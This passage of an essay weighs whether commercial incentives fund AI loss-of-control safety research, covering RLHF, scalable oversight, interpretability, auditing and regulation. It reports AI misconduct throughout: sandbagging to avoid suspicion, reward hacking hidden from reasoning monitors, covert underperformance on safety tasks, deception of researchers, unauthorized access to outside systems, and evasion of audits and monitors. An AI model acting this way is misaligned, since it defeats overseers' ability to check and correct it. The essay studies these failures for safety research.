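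Other evidence comes from models that write about their graders unprompted. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model, which in one case gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This is closer to loss of control than flattery is, because the model was managing what its overseers could find out.

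### Why variety may make it worse

Developers usually respond to a bad habit by varying the training so that the habit no longer earns reward. This works for a game-playing agent that learned to run right because the coin was always at the right end of the level, since developers can move the coin. It may fail with reward-seeking, because working out what the grader will reward earns reward in every task.

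*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking.

Suppose a developer trains a model on a million practice attempts, divided equally among different kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind has 100,000 chances to earn reward if there are 10 kinds, but only 100 if there are 10,000. A habit of looking for what the grader will reward can earn reward on all million attempts in both cases, so adding variety reduces the chances for narrow tricks but not for this habit.

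An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, reached the same hypothesis with a toy model. Even when reward-seeking was very rare at the start, enough variety in training made it dominant by the end. Each time reward-seeking was made ten times rarer at the start, the variety needed grew by a roughly constant factor. But *Physics of RL* also explains that this outcome is not inevitable, because in the extreme case a model could memorize a good action for every training situation and never represent reward.

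If the hypothesis is right, the encouraging results on beneficial traits are less reassuring, because a model that had learned to look for what evaluators want would also do well on unfamiliar tests of good behaviour. To distinguish such a model from one whose good behaviour is more dependable, developers would have to change what the model believes about its evaluators, as Højmark and colleagues did.

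### Shortcuts that models stop mentioning

Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached this reasoning. The run was small and not part of any product.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% during the run, while words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

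If the signs in the solutions reflect real shortcuts, the model took 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number it didn't mention in its reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46. Anyone who judged the model by counting suspicious words in its reasoning would have reported a large improvement. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts at about the same rate, so the penalty was probably the cause. Google cites this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

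One small run can't show how large the effect would be in a finished model, but its measurements confirm Leike's 2023 warning that a system may learn to avoid only the mistakes people would find.

### Which problems come from human feedback

Most of this recent evidence concerns reinforcement learning in general. The o3 run used automated graders, and Google's model was learning to avoid a penalty for shortcuts, so neither result depended on human preferences between answers. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that language models trained in four games with built-in loopholes often learned to exploit them without being told to. A company that stopped using human ratings but kept training on checked answers would still have these problems.

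Human feedback can reward flattery and a confident tone, which have no effect on a program that runs tests on code. An AI judge that has learned from human preferences may reward them too. This problem is hardest to avoid where no program can check the answer, as with much of the advice people would want from a very capable AI.

RLHF may still have contributed to the general problems, because it gave OpenAI its early experience of training language models with reinforcement learning. Its contribution was probably modest, since companies could improve their models' mathematics and coding by rewarding correct answers, and so had strong reason to try reinforcement learning even without a method for learning from preferences.

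RLHF's effect on the risk of losing control is mixed. It made models more obedient, which helps people control them, and made some kinds of misbehaviour easy to study. There is little evidence that it would restrain a capable model that behaved differently when it expected no one to check. In October 2026, METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, thought the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited.

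### The methods meant to follow RLHF

Defenders of RLHF reply that it was always meant to be the first part of a plan, and the early proposals of Christiano, Irving and Leike support this claim. Researchers call the later parts scalable oversight, which means finding ways to judge AI work that people cannot reliably evaluate unaided. But the plan reduces the risk of losing control only if the later parts work before companies build systems that need them.

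In 2023, Casper and colleagues described scalable oversight as an open problem. Some of the clearest progress since then has been in automated auditing, in which researchers use one AI model to question another and look for bad behaviour. Petri, the tool that Leike's team uses to measure alignment, works this way.

In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) tried to improve such auditors. They gave target models secret instructions to misbehave in particular ways, so they knew what a good audit should find. At first they rewarded the auditor either for findings that looked concerning or for naming the hidden behaviour. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established, so an overseer trained by reinforcement learning can evidently exploit its own grader.

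Training worked better when the reward came from a judge comparing two investigations of the same target and choosing the better one, much as human raters compare two answers in RLHF. Rosu and Wang also had to include targets with no hidden behaviour to keep the auditor from raising false alarms. After this training, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, scored 72.7 for the quality of its audits, compared with 68.0 for the more capable Claude Opus 4.6. The trained Haiku almost never reported hidden behaviour in targets that had none. It also did well on harder targets whose hidden behaviour came from training instead of instructions.

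These are real gains for a cheap model, but the tests used models that researchers had set up to misbehave in known ways. Rosu and Wang cite AuditBench, another 2026 study, which found that the auditing systems that companies use largely fail against models trained to resist them. A model that had learned to hide its aims from its developers would be more like the models trained to resist auditing.

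Auditing also covers only part of what Christiano wanted. An auditor can find a lie or a broken rule that people would recognize once they saw it, but auditing alone cannot establish whether a long piece of research is sound when no human expert can follow it. Leike's team at Anthropic had made little progress on supervising such work by January 2026.

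## Which loss-of-control research companies already pay for

Anthropic funded the supervision research of Leike's team even though it improved no current product, so at least one company pays for loss-of-control research without an early return. Companies seldom publish what they spend on each kind of safety research, so the evidence on how common this is comes mostly from their papers, the tools they use and the models they hold back.

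### Four features that made RLHF easy to fund

Customers could see that GPT-3 often ignored their instructions, and RLHF corrected this failure. Once the method worked, it brought commercial benefits within months. Measuring progress was cheap because a contractor only had to choose the better of two answers. Anyone could copy the algorithm, but a company that used it could keep much of the gain by keeping its data and model private and retaining its users.

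The early research had fewer of these advantages. In 2017, RLHF was used to train simulated robots to do backflips, which had no commercial market, and the first commercial use was years away. The four features better explain why companies adopted RLHF after 2020 than why researchers started working on it.

The four features also come from a single success, which isn't enough to show that they make research profitable. Other safety research may have had all four and failed, or had none of them and become profitable later. A fairer test starts from a list of problems drawn up before anyone knew how they would turn out.

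### Five problems from 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah, Christiano and others, lists five ways a machine learning system might cause accidents, with a cleaning robot as the running example. The last column of the table is a rough judgement of how much commercial use the research has found since.

| Problem | The cleaning robot | Commercial use by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision is too expensive to give often | It cannot ask its owner about every object before throwing it away | Large, through RLHF |
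| Reward hacking | Rewarded for seeing no mess, it covers its camera | Large, since companies began selling agents |
| New surroundings | Habits it learned in an office are dangerous in a factory | Large, usually under the name of robustness |
| Side effects | It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route | Small until recently |
| Safe exploration | It experiments with a wet mop and an electrical socket | Small, because developers mostly avoided the problem |

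RLHF addressed the problem of human supervision being too expensive, but it did much less for work that people cannot judge however much is spent on supervision. Companies took up the first problem, which had an immediate use in products.

Reward hacking was mainly a curiosity of game-playing programs until customers started paying for coding agents. Side effects are now becoming a commercial problem too. An agent that deletes a customer's files while finishing a task makes the same kind of mistake as a robot that knocks over a vase while crossing a room.

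Developers of language models mostly avoided the problem of safe exploration by letting models practise in simulations, where a bad attempt harms nobody. This works only if the simulation is isolated from real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

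Three of the five problems have found a large market and the other two are gaining one. In each case, demand came when the products changed rather than when the research improved. This is better than pessimists would expect, but the list was always likely to do well because its problems were deliberately chosen to be practical and possible to study with existing methods.

Leading companies have published very little of the more abstract research, such as attempts to define agency and optimization rigorously. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety nonprofit, was a leading supporter of this work. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) point out in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that the institute moved away from it after becoming pessimistic about getting significant results in time.

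### What three companies published

Delaney, Guest and Williams also made testable forecasts in September 2024. They collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted each into the category that fitted it best. They then asked whether each kind of research would help a company's reputation, satisfy regulators or make its AI more useful.

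| Kind of research | Papers | Share | Forecast for company research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | 39% | Stays strong, mainly for methods that are ready to use |
| Interpretability | 19 | 24% | Stays strong |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% | Stays strong |
| Tests for dangerous properties | 9 | 11% | Stays strong |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% | Grows if results are good |
| Power-seeking | 3 | 4% | Grows if models start to seek power |
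| Systems that are safe by design | 2 | 3% | Stays neglected |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | 3% | Grows somewhat |
| Deliberately built examples of misalignment | 1 | 1% | Stays neglected |
| Risks from interacting AI systems | 0 | 0% | Stays neglected |

Paper counts are a rough guide to spending, since one paper may take months of computing and another a few weeks of thought. Companies also have reason not to publish a method that improves their products, because competitors could copy it, or a defence that may fail once attackers can read about it. The counts could therefore understate the most commercially valuable research.

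The largest category is the one where safety and profit overlap most. Delaney and colleagues used RLHF as their example of safety research that makes a product more useful. They expected companies to prefer such methods to debate, a method that still needed years of work. The slow progress on supervising hard tasks fits that forecast.

Interpretability research, which made up a quarter of the published work, is harder to explain by profit. Few customers would notice progress in it, and its economic benefits were indirect, though good papers help a company hire researchers. Anthropic wrote most of the papers in this category, and Delaney and colleagues thought the company's history and values might explain this better than ordinary incentives.

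The forecast about deliberately built examples of misalignment has proved the least accurate. In this research, scientists train a model to have a fault, such as deceiving its users, so that they can study the fault. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to avoid this work because it might alarm the public, encourage regulation and create legal liability. A company that has shown how its products could be dangerous may find it harder to deny negligence later.

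But companies turned out to need such models for testing. The auditors that Rosu and Wang trained had to practise on targets with planted faults, and OpenAI's researchers helped give copies of o3 invented beliefs about its grader. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, cites the company's experience with adversarially designed training as partial evidence that its models are unlikely to have serious hidden faults. Nobody can say how much this research has grown without a recount by the same method. Delaney and colleagues judged each kind of research by what it would do for a company on its own, but this kind became useful mainly by making it possible to measure other research.

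Their forecast about power-seeking depended on models starting to seek power. In spring 2026, METR's *Progress Report* found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. Companies therefore have a strong commercial reason to study cheating, but a much weaker one to study power-seeking.

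The forecast about interacting systems may be wrong for a similar reason to the forecast about built examples. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for ways to cheat on an evaluation, according to Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026). Delaney and colleagues had thought companies would neglect such risks partly because nobody would know whom to blame when several systems interacted, but in this case all the agents belonged to OpenAI.

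Work on systems that are safe by design still depends heavily on public money. A British government agency has committed £59 million to a programme that seeks mathematical guarantees of safety. Arrow wanted support from outside the market for this kind of distant, uncertain research. Research on containing untrusted models had no papers in the 2024 count but has since gained a practical use. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) includes better containment among the company's responses to that summer's incidents.

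### The opposite complaint

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* argues that companies neglect harm from products in use. It covers 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025, 383 from five large AI companies and the rest from six American universities. The companies increasingly focused on aligning and testing models before release. Only 4% of their papers dealt with high-stakes issues after release, such as persuasion, misinformation, copyright, or use in medicine and finance.

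Research done before release need not be about distant catastrophes. This classification counts RLHF as alignment, along with much of the work that makes a chatbot pleasant to use. Such research is therefore not evidence that companies neglect their customers' problems to study catastrophes, so it doesn't show that the pessimists have the incentives backwards.

Commercial incentives cannot explain most of the gap either. The universities had no chatbot sales to protect, yet only 6% of their papers dealt with the same high-stakes problems. Lack of data is a more likely reason for the universities, because the companies hold the records of how people use their products. The keyword search of titles and abstracts may also have missed relevant work. For example, a paper on making models more truthful in general might not count, even if it led to fewer false medical answers.

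Still, the complaint shows that the first feature in the list, users seeing the failure, does not always hold. A teenager who spends six hours a day talking to a chatbot may not regard this as a fault in the product, and the company may not either until someone sues. Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, faces lawsuits over claims that its addictive design encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. A company that studied the question and published a bad result would be helping the plaintiffs, the same risk that Delaney and colleagues saw in building misaligned models.

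### Current research and the four features

The next table shows how current work rates on the four features, with RLHF in 2022 for comparison. The ratings are judgements based on the public record, and someone with access to the companies' accounts might change several of them.

| Research | Users see the failure | Pays off within months | Cheap to measure | Firm keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
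| RLHF in 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Largely |
| Repairing known, measurable failures | Often | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Catching reward hacking by agents | Sometimes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Interpretability tools for audits and monitoring | Rarely | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Tests for hidden deception | Rarely | Sometimes | No | Little |
| A full explanation of how a network works | No | No | No | Little |
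| Supervising work that people cannot check | Rarely | No | No | Possibly much |
| Systems that are safe by design | No | No | No | Unclear |

Interpretability appears twice because companies have moved from one kind to the other. Anthropic's team long aimed to break networks into understandable parts and explain how the parts produce behaviour. Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team now gave more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. Smith described it in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* as a turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly.

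Anthropic made the change partly because written reasoning may be getting less useful for catching misbehaviour. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. After an incident, investigators also want to know why the model acted as it did, and its own account may be incomplete.

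*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for this developed at Anthropic. One language model turns activations, the long lists of numbers that a network computes as it processes text, into a written description. A second model is trained to rebuild the original numbers from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, so the description has to carry information about the activations.

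This training does not reward the description for being true, so the researchers checked their findings by other methods. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases where the model took its situation to be a test without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the training code and versions of the tool for popular open models, so other laboratories can use this work for free. Two of the researchers, Jeff Wu and Daniel Ziegler, had worked on OpenAI's early RLHF papers.

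Anthropic now checks models in use with monitors built on tools that turn internal activity into text, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a main defence. Optimists can fairly count this as a success, since interpretability had almost no practical use in 2022 and a company relied on it in its daily operations by 2026. Pessimists can point out that the more distant goal of fully explaining a network lost priority. Profit need not be the reason, because that goal had proved very difficult and a charity might have made the same choice.

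Goodfire, an interpretability company, comes closer to the optimists' idea of an alignment windfall. Its researchers found a signal inside models that accompanies reward hacking, and trained probes to detect it. A probe is a small classifier that reads activations the model has already computed, so it can run continuously with little extra computation. Goodfire sells interpretability software for language models, the life sciences and robotics, so a drug researcher who pays to interpret a biology model may help fund methods for catching a deceptive agent. Goodfire has an interest in reporting that its methods work.

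Repairing measurable failures scores best after RLHF, and AI systems have started to do this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

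This makes one kind of safety research much cheaper, so companies should do more of it. But each of the ten failures came with a measure, so an agent could try a method, check the score and try again. An agent can't do this for a fault that nobody knows how to measure. Automation may therefore widen the gap between progress on failures that are easy to score and progress on those that matter most for loss of control. The small models also limit the result, since a fault that is obvious in a small model may be hidden in a large one.

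Tests for hidden deception, by contrast, address loss of control more directly than almost anything else in the table, but they are hard to do well. The experiments on reward-seeking required two specially trained copies of every version of the model. Ordinary tests are cheaper, but Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a good result may mean either that the model is honest or that it recognized the test. Customers cannot tell which, so they are unlikely to pay more for a better test.

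### What misalignment now costs

Companies have more reason to fund this work if misalignment delays products. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. The model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and had acted beyond the tasks they gave it, according to Gangwar (2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), citing the Wall Street Journal.

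The model's main selling point was that it could do more without human help. Deception and overreach made it less useful, because a customer who has to watch an agent constantly might as well do the work themselves. OpenAI could therefore make the model both safer and a better product by reducing these faults.

The decision is evidence against the pessimists' view that a company would release on schedule if customers had not noticed the danger. It only partly supports the optimists' view that such conflicts would become rarer. OpenAI also gave up fairly little, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two other models the week before, so it still had new products to sell. The next model in the series, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to *AI #195*, a newsletter by Zvi Mowshowitz.

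A less visible failure appeared in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that the model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the instructions presented the work as safety research and about 16% when they presented it as research to make AI more capable. An earlier model showed essentially no gap.

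OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about some tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. It thought the model would often have been right to refuse openly. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and the company did not find the exact cause. An outside customer would probably have concluded that the tasks were hard. OpenAI noticed because its own staff saw the model abandon working solutions and could then run the same kind of task under two descriptions.

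AI companies are now among the heaviest users of their own agents, so a fault that no ordinary customer would detect can still waste their time and computing power. It can also spoil the safety research they increasingly delegate to AI. Companies therefore have a self-interested reason to look for hidden failures that interfere with work they want done. But if a model did excellent work while pursuing aims of its own, the quality of its work would not alert them to the problem.

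Anthropic's security incidents also required a large investigation. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, then widened the search to roughly 481 million. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both Anthropic and OpenAI have also reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety. Much of the improvement in new models comes from this training, so slowing it is a sacrifice for companies competing for customers.

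Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that the company has given up a good deal for safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes his exchange with Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei listed steps from the past year that had cost Anthropic commercially, including support for a California safety law, strict filters on biological questions, the delay of a model called Mythos and a refusal to sell to Chinese companies. Calvin's contrary evidence includes heavy spending on computing to speed up AI research and a revised safety policy that dropped Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were acceptable.

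Mowshowitz accepts that the steps on Amodei's list were expensive but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to take several of them. Most of these steps concern legislation, misuse or the choice of customers, so they are weak evidence of how much the company will spend on loss-of-control research, though they are good evidence that it will sacrifice revenue for some safety goals.

### Low risk because the models are limited

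The gaps in what companies fund matter more if their safety work isn't already preventing loss of control. METR, which evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

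Anthropic first argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. It later argues that severe hidden misalignment across a wide range of situations is very unlikely. Jurkovic and colleagues found Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

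The reviewers' work was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Examples that Anthropic had left out of its public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

METR's wider study in the spring covered internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Where results were easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. It expected more robust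 rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

Companies are working hard to remove some of these limits, because customers want agents with the strategic judgement to run a project or negotiate a contract. A model that gets better at anticipating a competitor's moves may also get better at anticipating an investigator's. Commercial research is therefore weakening the limits that are the main reason the risk is low, while the research that would have to replace them as a safeguard scores worst on the four features.

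The limits may already be shrinking. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. In February, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) had put the risk from an earlier Claude model at "very low but not negligible", while finding several of the supporting claims weak.

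Outsiders can check only part of this. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive private information, then redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. It said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers. Evidence about how fast AI is speeding up research helps people judge the danger, but it can also help rivals catch up. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check much of the reasoning behind them.

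### Demand created by rules

A government can create a market for research that customers do not ask for. If a company must pass an audit before it can release a model, a method that satisfies the auditor is worth money, even when it prevents a failure that no user would see. Delaney and colleagues expected that rules about explaining AI decisions would help interpretability in this way. They also saw that companies might fear that better interpretability would encourage regulators to demand more of it.

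Most such arrangements are still voluntary. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated plans for managing serious risks in 2025, while a few jurisdictions were starting to make such practices legal requirements. In the United States, President Trump and AI companies agreed on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

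The minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the companies have to hire the auditors. Controls are also easier to audit than a model's aims. An auditor can find out whether a company tested a model before release and who approved the result. But Cotra argues that there is no settled way to measure whether the model would resist correction in some future situation. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but their training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. She worries that people are discussing audits before there are clear claims to audit.

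Delaney and colleagues warned that companies may prefer easy tests, and that outside testers may go along with this to win more work, as some financial auditors have done. They wanted governments and charities to fund tests as well, regardless of how much companies were already spending. METR thanks donors for support that let it expand its staff in 2026, so charitable money still pays for some of the closest outside scrutiny of these companies.

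Amodei has promised to give outside evaluators such as METR continuing access to Anthropic, similar to what employees have, and has compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes, while a bank cannot send its supervisor away. Gyges adds that METR has too few people for the job and that some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, which METR itself discloses.

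Even a weak auditor may increase spending on some loss-of-control research. Companies will want records of what their agents did, monitors that produce evidence, and tests with results they can show outsiders. Interpretability tools and automated audits could both benefit. Research on supervising work that people cannot check will gain much less until there is a standard that a company could fail without it. Writing that standard would require some of the same research.
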